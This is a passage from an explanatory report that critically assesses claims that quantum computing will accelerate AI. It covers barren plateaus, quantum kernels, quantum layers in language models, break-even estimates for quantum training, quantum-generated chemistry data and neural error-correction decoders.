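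This is a pattern across many cases, and Cerezo and colleagues don't claim to have proved it in general. They describe several ways around it:

- They constructed circuits that have no plateau and that ordinary computers cannot simulate, assuming that certain codes are secure. These circuits borrow from algorithms like Shor's, and *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026), a review, considers such constructions of no practical use for machine learning.
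- A developer might find a good starting point, where the slopes are large, without confining the circuit to any known small space.
- A simulation that is accurate at the start of training may become unreliable as the settings change. This doesn't seem to happen to quantum convolutional networks, a popular design, on standard tests.
- Polynomial-time simulation can still be too slow in practice, which leaves room for a smaller quantum speedup.
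- An ordinary computer can sometimes train a circuit whose random outputs it could not efficiently produce. A developer could train such a model on ordinary hardware and use a quantum computer only to generate samples.

Others dispute how widely the argument applies. *Taming Barren Plateaus in Arbitrary Parameterized Quantum Circuits without Sacrificing Expressibility* (2025) describes a way to modify any circuit so that it has no barren plateau. It shows that if ordinary computers could simulate the modified circuits on average, they could also simulate arbitrary trainable circuits on average, and nobody knows whether that is possible. This is a good reason not to treat the pattern as a law. But a circuit can be hard to simulate and still be useless for learning, so the result doesn't show that the modified circuits are good models.

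*Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) also finds that avoiding a plateau does not by itself make a circuit easy to simulate, but ordinary computers can simulate all of the paper's plateau-free examples. In one example, the state of *n* qubits stays within a space of *n* + 1 dimensions. For 50 qubits, that is 51 dimensions instead of about 10¹⁵. The paper does not claim a quantum advantage. *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration* (2026) finds that hardware errors can also make a circuit easier to simulate, and leaves open whether any trainable circuit can avoid plateaus and still have an advantage.

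Some designers now plan for simulation from the start. In *Random Quantum Circuits as Seeds for Continuous Generative Models* (2026), a quantum circuit supplies random inputs. The trainable part, which the paper calls "quantum inspired", is deliberately simple enough for an ordinary computer to evaluate, so it can be trained with backpropagation and without noise.

### Quantum kernels and a proven advantage

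Another approach, the quantum kernel method, keeps the quantum circuit fixed. A kernel is a formula that scores the similarity of two data items. The quantum computer encodes each item in a quantum state and measures how much the two states overlap. An ordinary program then classifies a new item by a weighted vote of the training examples, in which similar examples count more.

Finding the best weights for this vote is easy for an ordinary computer. Calculating the similarities is harder, because a million training examples form about 500 billion pairs. If the encoding spreads the items across all the dimensions of 50 qubits, their overlaps are around 2⁻⁵⁰, and the quantum computer can't distinguish similar items from different ones in any reasonable number of runs.

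For one specially constructed problem, quantum kernels have a proven exponential advantage. Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme published the proof in 2021, and IBM's *Quantum kernels can solve machine learning problems that are hard* summarizes it. The problem uses discrete logarithms. For example, when 2 is raised to the powers 1 to 10 and each result is divided by 11, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. Suppose a number is labelled A if its exponent is between 1 and 5, and B otherwise. In numerical order, the labels for 1 to 10 are B, A, B, A, A, B, B, A, B, A, which looks random, but sorting the numbers by exponent puts all five As before the five Bs.

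No known ordinary algorithm can find the exponents in a reasonable time when the divisor is hundreds of digits long, but Shor's quantum algorithm can. The quantum kernel represents each number as a superposition of the numbers whose exponents follow its own, so the superpositions for numbers with nearby exponents overlap, which makes the pattern easy to learn. Liu, Arunachalam and Temme proved that no efficient ordinary method can do better than guessing, provided that discrete logarithms are as hard to compute as cryptographers believe. The quantum advantage remains despite random measurement errors.

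IBM, which sells quantum computers, acknowledges that the data must have this cyclical structure and that useful cases are probably beyond current hardware. Cryptographers use discrete logarithms because the results look patternless, and there is no sign that text, photographs or medical records contain hidden patterns of this kind. The proof shows that quantum models can't be dismissed in principle, but it gives no reason to expect an advantage on the data that AI developers use.

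Even when a quantum circuit is hard to simulate, an ordinary model may learn its outputs from examples, as Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues showed in *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (2021). Suppose a circuit takes in 100 numbers as amplitudes. However complicated the circuit is, its average output is a sum of products of two inputs, each product multiplied by a coefficient. There are only 5,050 coefficients. Calculating them from the circuit may be impractical, but an ordinary program can work them out from 5,050 examples with accurate labels.

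Data don't help an ordinary computer solve the discrete logarithm problem. It can already make as many labelled examples as needed by choosing exponents and calculating the powers. If examples were enough to learn the pattern, discrete logarithms would not be hard. Huang and colleagues developed a test that compares a quantum kernel with an ordinary one before training. If the two treat the data in much the same way, no choice of labels can give the quantum kernel a large advantage. The team found a large advantage in simulations of up to 30 qubits, but only after choosing the labels to favour the quantum model.

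### Benchmarks on small tasks

In 2024 Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld published the best-known comparison of quantum and ordinary models. They tested 12 popular quantum models on six kinds of classification task, using 160 datasets and simulations of up to 18 qubits. Ordinary models with standard settings did better overall. Quantum models often performed as well or better with their entanglement removed, which suggests that the quantum effects weren't responsible for their performance. All three researchers worked at Xanadu, which builds quantum computers, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

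Tobias Fellner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 forecasting benchmark. They carefully tuned every model and used 27 tasks based on three chaotic systems. The quantum models often failed to match simple ordinary models of similar complexity.

Both studies relied on simulation, which limited the size of the circuits. Early neural networks also did poorly on small tasks, so these results don't rule out better performance from much larger circuits. But barren plateaus become a problem in larger circuits.

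### Quantum layers in large models

In 2026 several groups inserted small quantum circuits into already trained language models. *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing whole blocks of layers in the largest of these models, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion weights. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes adding two-qubit circuits to one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1. Both teams include researchers from Multiverse Computing, which sells quantum and quantum-inspired software.

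Two other groups worked with smaller models. In *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models* (2026), Knitter, Kim and colleagues used a quantum circuit to decide whether film reviews are positive. They work at IonQ, which makes the quantum computer they tested, and at its partner QuantumBasel. In *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), the university researchers Syfullah and Khalil examined whether such circuits help a model judge statements about the positions of objects in photographs.

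The table gives the main results. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 9 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

| Experiment | Ordinary model | Quantum part | Where it ran | Result | Ordinary comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aizpurua and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 1,024 circuits of 2 qubits, added to one layer | Simulation, with some text on an IBM machine | Perplexity 8.75 | 8.88 without the circuits; 8.59 with a much larger ordinary matrix |
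| Amoussou and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 32 circuits of 8 qubits, replacing one important block | Simulation; an IBM machine ran related versions | Perplexity 9.31 | 9.01 with an ordinary network of about the same size |
| Knitter and colleagues | Sentence model, about 110 million weights | One circuit of 18 qubits | IonQ machine | 90.8% correct | 89.6% |
| Syfullah and Khalil | LLaVA-OneVision, about 0.9 billion weights | One layer of 8-qubit circuits | Simulation only | 80.7% correct | 78.4% after full retraining; 79.0% after training a few added weights |

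In all four experiments, the teams trained the quantum circuits by simulating them on ordinary computers. They could use backpropagation only because the circuits were small enough to simulate. Any improvement came from training a slightly different model, and the quantum hardware only ran some of the circuits after training.

The quantum hardware contributed little in the Llama experiment. Each two-qubit circuit multiplies four numbers by a table of 16 numbers. IBM's 156-qubit machine took just over three minutes to run all 1,024 circuits for a single token, and four hours and 24 minutes for a complete text. An ordinary processor needs microseconds per token. The perplexity of 8.75 comes from a noise-free calculation. Accuracy on tests of general knowledge changed by less than one percentage point. When Aizpurua and colleagues added circuits to 192 layers, perplexity improved by 5.5%, but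 the model did worse on reasoning tests.

The added circuits have only 6,144 weights, and they achieve nearly half the improvement of an unrestricted ordinary matrix with 16.8 million. But an ordinary program can store and apply the same small tables, so this saving comes from the design and doesn't need a quantum computer.

### Checking whether the quantum effects matter

Amoussou and colleagues ran the most informative checks. In one training run, the full quantum module had a perplexity of 9.23 (lower is better). Switching off the gates that entangle the qubits lowered it to 8.99. Leaving the circuits at random settings and training only the ordinary parts around them gave 9.08. These results give no evidence that entanglement helped, but they don't prove that it does harm, because most of the controls used a single run. This matches what Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld found on much smaller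 tasks.

The same team replaced eight consecutive blocks of Qwen3 with one quantum module, which removed 16% of the model's weights and raised perplexity by only 0.9%. However, those blocks contribute little to the model, and deleting them would save just as many weights. With simulated hardware noise, the module was only 1.4% better than deletion, and errors on the real machine were about twice as large as the simulation assumed. Amoussou and colleagues claim no quantum advantage and say the ordinary network was usually better.

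The gains in the other two experiments may be due to chance. Knitter and colleagues tested their machine on 250 reviews, so its lead of 1.2 percentage points amounts to about three reviews, and the standard error is 1.8 points. They also report 91.2% with an error filter, but they tuned the filter on the same reviews they used for testing. Their most prominent claim, a 24% reduction in errors, compares ordinary classifiers with a noise-free simulation that scored 92.1%. If the circuit is a better classifier, an ordinary computer can simulate it and get better results than the quantum computer.

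Syfullah and Khalil tried 16 ways of inserting a quantum layer and trained each once. Fifteen were between 78.2% and 79.2% accurate, close to the ordinary models, and one reached 80.7%. They chose the best one using the same 1,097 examples on which they reported its accuracy. They acknowledge this, and that they didn't compare it with an ordinary layer of the same size. The best model was no safer from deliberately altered images, and in one such attack it got 40% right, compared with 50% for the ordinary model.

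*Quantum-Inspired Self-Attention in a Large Language Model* (Kuznetsov, Ismagilov and Campos, 2026) reports a more spectacular result without using quantum hardware. The researchers replaced part of a tiny language model with ordinary calculations modelled on quantum measurement and trained it on Shakespeare. They report a loss 13 times lower than with the standard design, although the model took 2.6 times as long to run. One of their employers belongs to Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. At best, the improvement is an effect of architecture, and the figure is hard to believe. A loss of 0.16 means the model typically gave the correct next character a probability of about 85% after seeing at most 16 characters. This is equivalent to 0.23 bits per character, while Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text contains between 0.6 and 1.3. An error in the test, such as the answers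 leaking into the input, seems more likely than such a large improvement.

### Time and energy

IonQ's experiment is unusual because Knitter and colleagues measured the quantum computer's actual power use. They ran circuits of 10 to 28 qubits and found that energy use grew roughly in proportion to the number of qubits, while it grew exponentially for a graphics processor simulating the same circuits. Extending the two trends, they estimate that the quantum computer would use less energy than the graphics processor beyond about 34 qubits.

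This would matter only if someone needed that particular circuit. An ordinary classifier was nearly as accurate, and it can judge a review with under a thousand multiplications once the language model has processed the text. Knitter and colleagues also acknowledge that there are much more efficient ways to simulate circuits with so few layers. They expect quantum hardware to beat those methods too, but they haven't tested this.

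The energy measurements used 600 runs per circuit, while the accuracy test at 18 qubits used 20,000. The 18-qubit circuit has 63 two-qubit gates, and Knitter and colleagues give rough figures of 0.9 milliseconds per gate and 5 kilowatts for the machine. At 20,000 runs, the gates alone would take about 19 minutes and use about 1.6 kilowatt-hours for a single film review. The graphics processor in the comparison could run at full power for almost 22 hours on that much energy.

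For Qwen3, each token required three jobs on IBM's machine, each taking about a minute and a half. Amoussou and colleagues estimate that measuring perplexity on one standard collection of text would take around a million jobs, or nearly three years. Syfullah and Khalil's simulated layers took 3.2 to 7.2 hours to train, compared with 6.6 hours for the ordinary model, but the two used different stopping rules, so the times don't show a speedup.

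Faster hardware would help with these delays, but it would not make the small circuits useful. Aizpurua and colleagues base their hopes on larger ones. They calculate that a ten-qubit circuit with about 2,000 settings can represent a transformation that would otherwise need 524,000. But an ordinary computer can store the same 2,000 settings, and it can easily simulate the circuit because ten qubits have only 1,024 amplitudes. Only circuits far too large to simulate would need a quantum computer, and those would still have to be trainable and outperform an ordinary network. Amoussou and colleagues, who also hope to use fewer weights this way, say it is unclear whether any useful circuits of that kind exist.

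## What it would cost to train a large model on a quantum computer

A quantum computer could also speed up the search for a neural network's weights without changing the network itself. This is the most direct version of the convergence argument, because the result would be an ordinary model that cost less to train. Spiropulu and Neven give the boldest estimate of the saving.

The estimate is for a network with *n* weights and *n* training examples. On ordinary hardware, each pass through the data runs *n* examples through *n* weights, so *t* passes take t·n² steps. A quantum computer would take *n* steps to write the data into a QRAM and then log *n* steps per pass, for a total of n + t·log n. If *n* is a trillion (10¹²) and *t* is 1, the ordinary computer needs 10²⁴ steps and the quantum computer about 10¹². Nearly all of the quantum computer's steps go into loading the data, so training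 a second network on the same data would take only about 40 more.

The ordinary figure is, if anything, too low. At 20 tokens per weight and 6 FLOP per weight per token, training a model with a trillion weights takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. But the 40 quantum steps are very different from FLOP. Each involves a trillion-entry memory that nobody knows how to build, and the quantum formula leaves out constant factors and how long a step takes. The letter *t* counts passes through the data in the ordinary formula, but in the quantum formula it counts uses of the loaded data, and each use produces a single prediction in the algorithm behind that formula.

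### A trained network without its weights

That algorithm comes from Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd (2021), in *A quantum algorithm for training wide and deep classical neural networks*. It applies to extremely wide networks, in which each weight has to change only slightly during training. The output then changes almost in proportion to the weights, and a formula gives the average output of the trained network for a new item:

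k · K⁻¹y

Here y lists the labels of the training examples (+1 or −1), K is a table of the similarity between each pair of training examples, and k lists the similarity of the new item to each of them. These similarities come from a rule called the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the network's design. Finding K⁻¹y means solving *n* linear equations, which is what HHL and its successors do.

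Two of Aaronson's four conditions are easy to meet here. In a deep enough network, the condition number of K is at most (1 + 1/n)/(1 − 1/n), or 1.004 for 512 examples. Most similarities between different examples are close to zero, so Zlokapa and colleagues keep only about log *n* entries per row. The other two conditions, loading and readout, depend on the data. For loading, the researchers assume a QRAM. For readout, they used an ordinary computer to check how many measurements the algorithm would need to tell handwritten eights from nines. The number grew no faster than log *n*, but they tested at most 512 examples, which is little evidence of how it would grow with a trillion.

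The algorithm returns only the sign of one prediction, not the network's weights, so every new item requires another run on a quantum computer that can still access the training data. A language model would need at least one run per token, and it has to choose each token from tens of thousands of options rather than two classes. The weights of extremely wide networks also barely change during training, so these networks can't develop new internal features suited to the data. Many researchers consider that ability a large part of why deep learning works.

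The exponential speedup is relative to gradient descent, but an ordinary computer can take a shortcut too. In the case that Zlokapa and colleagues prove, K is so close to diagonal that they can ignore its off-diagonal entries, and doing so made no visible difference in the test with eights and nines. The prediction then becomes a vote of the training examples, weighted by similarity, which an ordinary computer can estimate from a random sample. If the vote is 55 to 45 and the weights are roughly equal, about 400 examples will usually show which side is ahead, whether the training set has a thousand examples or a trillion. A closer vote requires a larger sample, but the number of quantum measurements grows in the same proportion, so the exponential speedup disappears in this case. It might remain for a second design, a convolutional network, where keeping some of the off-diagonal entries improved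 accuracy, but the researchers have only numerical evidence for that design.

### Turning training into linear equations

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models*, stay closer to how developers train models. They treat gradient descent as a differential equation that the computer follows in small steps. The slopes depend nonlinearly on the weights, but a quantum solver handles only linear equations. Carleman linearization gets around this by treating products of weights as extra variables.

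Suppose a network has one weight, *u* is its distance from some reference point, and each training step replaces *u* with 0.5u + 0.1u². Call the square *v*. Squaring the rule shows that each step replaces *v* with 0.25v plus terms in u³ and u⁴. Dropping those terms leaves two linear rules:

- *u* becomes 0.5u + 0.1v
- *v* becomes 0.25v

Starting from *u* = 1, the exact values are 0.6, 0.336, 0.179 and 0.093. The linear rules give 0.6, 0.325, 0.169 and 0.086, so the error never exceeds 0.011 and soon shrinks. But if the original rule is 1.5*u* + 0.1*u*², the error grows from 0.03 after two steps to 0.25 after three and 1.4 after four. The method works when training is dissipative, meaning that it pulls the weights together so that small errors die out.

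For a large network, the whole procedure has five steps:

1. An ordinary computer trains the full network, and the developer then deletes most of its weights.
2. The developer writes the slopes as polynomials in the remaining weights and adds the products of weights as variables, up to a chosen order.
3. The equations for all T training steps go into one large linear system.
4. The quantum computer loads the starting weights and solves the system.
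5. Repeated measurements recover the largest of the final weights, and an ordinary computer puts them back into the network.

With a billion weights, products of up to three weights and 100 training steps, the system has about 10²⁹ unknowns, whose values fit into the amplitudes of 97 qubits. The running time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. This comes close to what Gabor and colleagues hoped for, since the computer handles all the training steps together. But the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, or to its square if training is only nearly dissipative.

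The method also needs sparsity in three places. Only a few of the starting weights can be nonzero, or loading them requires a QRAM. Each weight's update must depend on only a few other weights, or the solver becomes slow. Only a few of the final weights can matter, or reading them out takes too long.

Liu and colleagues used ordinary computers to test whether real training meets these conditions. They took an image-recognition network with 7 million weights, kept the largest 10%, and measured how the error surface curved as training continued. At first it curved upwards in most of the directions that mattered, and their estimate of the linearization error fell. Then the few downward-curving directions dominated, and the estimate grew exponentially. They therefore propose reading out the weights every 100 steps and reloading them, although accuracy drops each time. For a network with 103 million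 weights, they could check only the starting point.

In this scheme, an ordinary computer does the expensive initial training, so even a perfect quantum computer would speed up only what comes afterwards. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may not be able to write down the slopes of a complicated network in the required form. An ordinary algorithm is unlikely to solve every dissipative equation of this type efficiently, because it could then also efficiently solve everything a quantum computer can. But training neural networks could still be a special case that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently.

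Other groups have built on the method. *Towards efficient quantum algorithms for diffusion probabilistic models* (2025) adapts it to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. In *Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) apply it to training models to resist attacks, in which a program keeps looking for small changes to the input that mislead the model. Their test model had 60 weights.

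### A break-even point after 300 billion years

None of these papers gives a running time in seconds. Tu, Dubynskyi and colleagues (2025) calculated one for HHL alone, without loading or readout, in *Towards identifying possible fault-tolerant advantage of quantum linear system algorithms*. They found that HHL could overtake an ordinary solver at between 2³³ and 2⁴⁸ equations, after about ten days on 100,000 physical qubits. But they assumed an ordinary computer that performs only a billion operations a second. An A100 graphics processor running at 1% of its peak speed would do that computer's ten days of work in about five minutes.

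Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues applied this cost model to the whole procedure of Liu and colleagues in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (2026). Their estimate covers 100 training steps of an image-recognition network, with 2,048 images per step, products of up to three weights, and error tolerances of 1%. It assumes a quantum computer that performs a T gate, the most resource-intensive operation on an error-corrected machine, in 10 nanoseconds. In the main example, only 100 of the network's weights are nonzero.

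They make three comparisons, each more complete than the last:

- *The solver alone.* The quantum solver overtakes an ordinary solver for the same equations at about 1,000 weights, after 10⁹ seconds, or more than 30 years.
- *The solver with loading and readout.* The break-even point moves to about a million weights and 10¹⁹ seconds.
- *The whole procedure against ordinary gradient descent.* The break-even point is at about 10²¹ weights and more than 10²⁰ seconds, which is trillions of years.

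The last jump in size happens because the first two comparisons are with a very slow method, solving Carleman's equations on an ordinary computer, which nobody uses to train a network. At 1,000 weights, the quantum solver breaks even with this method after 30 years, but the formulas give about three minutes for gradient descent on the same slow processor.

Other assumptions about the number of nonzero weights give somewhat lower figures. Wolf and colleagues summarize the result as a break-even point beyond 10²⁰ weights and 10¹⁹ seconds. That time is about 300 billion years, more than 20 times the age of the universe. A model with a trillion weights, large by today's standards, would be a hundred million times too small to break even.

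Most of the time goes into readout, because every measurement needs a new run. For *r* nonzero weights and an error of ε, readout takes about r³/ε² runs, which is ten billion for 100 weights. By the formulas in the paper, each run takes about 570 years at the break-even size. The time per run also grows with r², so the total time grows with r⁵. For the quantum solver to keep its scaling advantage, *r* has to grow more slowly than the fifth root of the number of weights, which is about 250 for a trillion weights. If a tenth of the weights remain, as in the tests by Liu and colleagues, the quantum solver does not break even at any size.

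An ordinary computer also has to calculate the slopes once to set up the equations, and this takes about as long as one step of gradient descent. Since the quantum computer replaces only 100 steps at a time, even an infinitely fast one would make training at most 100 times faster. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold speedup equals 2.9 years of that growth.

### Which assumptions decide the result

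Several assumptions favour the quantum computer. The assumed time of 10 nanoseconds per T gate is thousands of times more optimistic than Babbush and colleagues' estimate. They put a Toffoli gate, which takes only a few T gates to build, at 170 microseconds. Wolf and colleagues assume that training is dissipative and that the second and third derivatives of the error require no computation, and they leave out failed runs. The quantum computer also returns only 100 of the weights, whereas gradient descent returns all of them.

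The choice of solver greatly increases the quantum computer's estimated running time. Wolf and colleagues used an old version of HHL because it is the only one with a published resource estimate at this level of detail. Its running time grows as κ²/ε², where κ is the condition number, while that of the best known solvers grows as about κ log(1/ε). With the values in the paper, the two differ by a factor of roughly 400,000, ignoring constant factors. The readout could also take fewer runs. Wolf and colleagues mention that the best possible method for reading out a full state needs at least about 1/ε² measurements per weight. If 100 weights took only 100/ε² runs, the number of runs would fall from ten billion to a million.

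The table shows what happens when these changes go into their formulas for 100 nonzero weights.

| Assumptions | Break-even size (weights) | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 10²¹ | 6 trillion years |
| One A100 instead of the slow processor | 4 × 10²⁶ | 7 trillion years |
| Better quantum solver | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10 million years |
| Better solver and better readout | 10¹¹ | 800 years |
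| Better solver and readout, against one A100 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1,100 years |

The published figure therefore depends heavily on its assumptions. Two algorithmic improvements, one of which already exists, would bring the break-even size down to that of current language models, but only if the quantum computer is compared with a single slow processor. With one A100 chip as the comparison, the break-even size is again tens of thousands of times larger than a model with a trillion weights. Developers use thousands of these chips at once. According to Wolf and colleagues, training Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA model took about a million hours of A100 time, or 118 years on one chip, and was finished in 21 days on 2,048 chips.

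Quantum computers could share the work too, because the readout runs are independent. With the better solver, each run takes well under a day, so a million fault-tolerant machines could finish in less than a day work that would take one machine centuries. They would still produce only 100 weights after 100 training steps, and a full training run takes many thousands of steps. The conclusion would change substantially only with a method that handles far more nonzero weights or uses the solution without reading it out.

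### Algorithms nobody has found yet

The fact that one procedure needs a lot of computation is weak evidence against quantum training in general. Within about a decade of HHL, researchers greatly reduced the computation needed to solve linear equations on a quantum computer, and they could do the same for training. A computer that trains a model with a trillion weights has to read about 2 × 10¹³ tokens and write 10¹² weights, which is far less work than the roughly 10²⁶ FLOP that ordinary training takes. No known theorem rules out a quantum method that needs vastly fewer steps than ordinary training.

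A new method would still face the computational demands that ruled this one out. Reading out a dense network takes at least about one measurement per weight, and if the model stays inside the quantum computer, as Zlokapa and colleagues propose, every answer requires another quantum computation. A new method would also need a way to represent the slopes without first calculating them all on an ordinary machine. Wolf and colleagues suggest that this might be possible for networks with a compact mathematical description, for example through symmetries or shared weights, but they know of no such construction for ordinary dense networks.

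Someone who expects quantum computers to make training much cheaper is therefore relying on an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. That isn't unreasonable over several decades, but it is a poor basis for a forecast about the next few years, because once the algorithm was discovered, somebody would still have to build a machine large enough to run it.

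## How AI and quantum computing help each other

A quantum computer could help AI by producing data for an ordinary model to learn from, without training the model itself. AI already helps engineers build and run quantum computers. The fourth premise of the convergence argument is that these two kinds of help reinforce each other. For this to bring general AI sooner, AI has to improve quantum computers, and better quantum computers have to improve AI broadly, not just models of molecules.

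### Simulated molecules as training data

Chemists can predict how a molecule behaves if they know its energy for each arrangement of its atoms. This energy is hard to calculate because each electron affects all the others. If 50 electrons share 50 orbitals (the regions they can occupy), there are about 10²⁸ ways to distribute them, and an exact description needs an amplitude for each. A quantum computer can hold all these amplitudes in 100 qubits.

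To turn this into training data, researchers would follow four steps:

1. They choose a set of molecules and arrangements of atoms.
2. For each arrangement, the quantum computer prepares an approximation of the electrons' lowest-energy state and finds its energy by phase estimation, which HHL also uses.
3. They train an ordinary neural network to predict the energy from the positions of the atoms.
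4. The network then estimates energies for new arrangements in a fraction of a second, without a quantum computer.

Chemists already train such networks on energies calculated by ordinary computers. Spiropulu and Neven point out that a network can only be as accurate as its training data, and that ordinary methods struggle when electrons are strongly correlated. They acknowledge that these methods sometimes approximate lowest-energy states well, but see a clearer need for quantum computers to simulate how a system changes over time. Some of these data would be nearly impossible to get by experiment. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that a one-second stream of measurements from matter like that in fusion fuel would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

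Data from quantum computers will probably be scarce for a long time. In 2021 Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated that a single energy calculation for the active part of nitrogenase, an enzyme that makes ammonia, would take just under four days on four million physical qubits. At that speed, one machine would produce about 90 examples a year. Meta's OMol25 dataset of 2025 contains over 100 million calculations made with a faster, approximate method. Quantum algorithms have become faster since 2021, but researchers would still probably use quantum data to correct a model trained mostly on approximate data.

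### Google's echo experiment

The best evidence that a quantum computer can already produce data beyond the reach of ordinary ones comes from Google's Willow chip. Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2025), in *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics*, measured out-of-time-order correlators (OTOCs), which show how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system. The chip does the following:

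1. It runs a random circuit forwards.
2. It flips a qubit some distance from the one it will measure.
3. It runs the circuit backwards.
4. It applies another operation to the qubit it will measure, repeats the first three steps, and measures that qubit.

If the effect of the flip hasn't reached the measured qubit, running the circuit backwards restores that qubit and the correlator is 1. If it has, the echo is imperfect, and its strength depends on the circuit's details. Running the circuit forwards and backwards once gives the first-order correlator, and doing it twice gives the second-order one.

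Ordinary computers can sometimes approximate the first-order correlator by random sampling that ignores some of the interference. On circuits of 40 qubits, sampling was about as accurate as the chip. In the second-order correlator, many more contributions reinforce or cancel each other. For the part that depends on this interference, the chip's results correlated with the exact values at about 0.97, compared with 0.59 for sampling.

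The team then ran circuits of 65 qubits, for which nobody has exact values, and estimated the accuracy of the results from smaller circuits. According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of such claims, Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 3.2 years per circuit, while the chip needed 2.1 hours. By that estimate, the chip is about 13,000 times faster, but only compared with the best method the team knew for ordinary computers.

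Other researchers have looked for better methods. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) argues against one candidate, which compresses the quantum state by keeping only its most important correlations. In November 2026, Liu, Quek and colleagues presented a more serious challenge in *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics*. Their algorithm calculates both correlators in polynomial time for qubits arranged in a line, and was more accurate than Google's experiment even on deeper circuits.

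The algorithm works because chaos makes most contributions cancel out. Those that remain depend mainly on the positions of the boundaries between regions the disturbance has and hasn't reached. On a line, each boundary is a point, so an ordinary computer can keep track of all the possible positions. Willow's qubits form a two-dimensional grid, where a boundary is a curve with too many possible shapes to list. Liu, Quek and colleagues also rely on a physical assumption, which they support with theory and numerical tests but don't prove. *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026) provides a proof for the first-order correlator on a line. These results weaken Google's claim for the grid but don't refute it.

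Spiropulu and Neven say the experiment was the first time a quantum computer outperformed supercomputers on an AI-relevant algorithm. That description is generous, because the 65-qubit circuits were random and the results had no practical use. The team showed how the method could be useful by recovering one unknown setting of a 34-qubit system, but the measurement data came from a simulation on an ordinary computer.

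In a separate experiment, researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, used echoes between atomic nuclei to learn about the shapes of two small organic molecules. The quantum simulations needed at most 15 qubits, so an ordinary computer could easily run them. Spiropulu and Neven hope to extend the method to proteins bound to membranes or drugs, for which AI models lack data. The database behind today's protein models took fifty years to assemble, so a new source of data would be valuable to biologists.

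### Learning from quantum states

A quantum computer can also learn from data already in quantum form. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with up to 40 qubits on an earlier Google chip. In one task, they had to learn about an unknown quantum state from many copies of it before they knew which property they would have to predict.

Measuring whether a qubit is 0 or 1 destroys the information about whether its two amplitudes have the same sign. But a joint measurement on two copies can show both whether their readings match and whether their signs match. Over many pairs, the frequency of matches shows how strongly the state has each property. For states of *n* qubits, the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to *n*. Measuring the copies one at a time requires a number of copies that grows as 2ⁿ, which is about a million for 20 qubits.

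A better ordinary algorithm can't remove this advantage, because the advantage comes from needing fewer measurements, not from processing them faster. However, the researchers prepared the states on the chip itself. Learning from nature this way would require sensors that pass quantum states to the processor without measuring them, and Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that this technology is still missing.

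### The long path through better chips

Quantum simulation could most plausibly bring general AI sooner by helping to find new materials for better chips, which would benefit every kind of AI. Sevilla and Moreno raised this possibility in 2019 but left the question open.

Past changes in chip materials suggest that it would take a long time. In 2007 Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based insulator in place of silicon dioxide, after about a decade of research across the industry. Researchers made the first carbon nanotube transistors in 1998, but these still haven't replaced silicon transistors in commercial processors. Researchers can use simulation to find a promising material, but engineers then have to make it, deposit it evenly on wafers, connect it to everything else on the chip and show that it lasts for years.

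The gain might also be modest. While training compute grows fivefold a year, a new material that doubled the performance of AI chips would be worth five months of progress. It would be worth 1.7 years if growth came only from better chips.

### What an error-correction decoder does

The use of AI to improve quantum computing is much further along than the reverse, especially in error correction. A quantum computer repeatedly checks whether neighbouring qubits agree, and a program called a decoder uses these checks to work out which errors probably occurred.

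Suppose five qubits should all have the same value, and four checks compare each qubit with the next. If only the check between the second and third qubits shows a difference, either the first two have flipped or the last three have. With an error rate of 1% per qubit, two flips are about 100 times more likely than three, so the decoder flips the first two back. If the last three had flipped instead, this correction leaves all five qubits with the wrong value.

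Real decoding is harder because the checks can also fail, and because errors can change the sign of an amplitude as well as flip a qubit. In the surface code, one logical qubit consists of a *d* × *d* square of qubits plus *d*² − 1 more that carry out the checks. The distance, *d*, is the smallest number of errors that can change the logical qubit without any check detecting them. Superconducting machines repeat the checks about once a microsecond, so a slower decoder falls further and further behind.

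The standard decoder, called matching, looks for the most likely set of errors that would explain the failed checks. An improved version, correlated matching, also accounts for single faults that cause several kinds of error. Neither uses machine learning. A neural decoder learns from simulated examples, each with the check results and whether the logical qubit ended up wrong. It can then train further on data from a real machine, whose errors rarely follow a simple model.

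### Accuracy, speed and training cost

Google introduced its neural decoder AlphaQubit in 2024. According to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), it reduced the logical error rate by a factor of 2.18 for each increase of two in code distance, compared with 2.04 for correlated matching. But it took about 24 microseconds per cycle, far too long for a superconducting machine.

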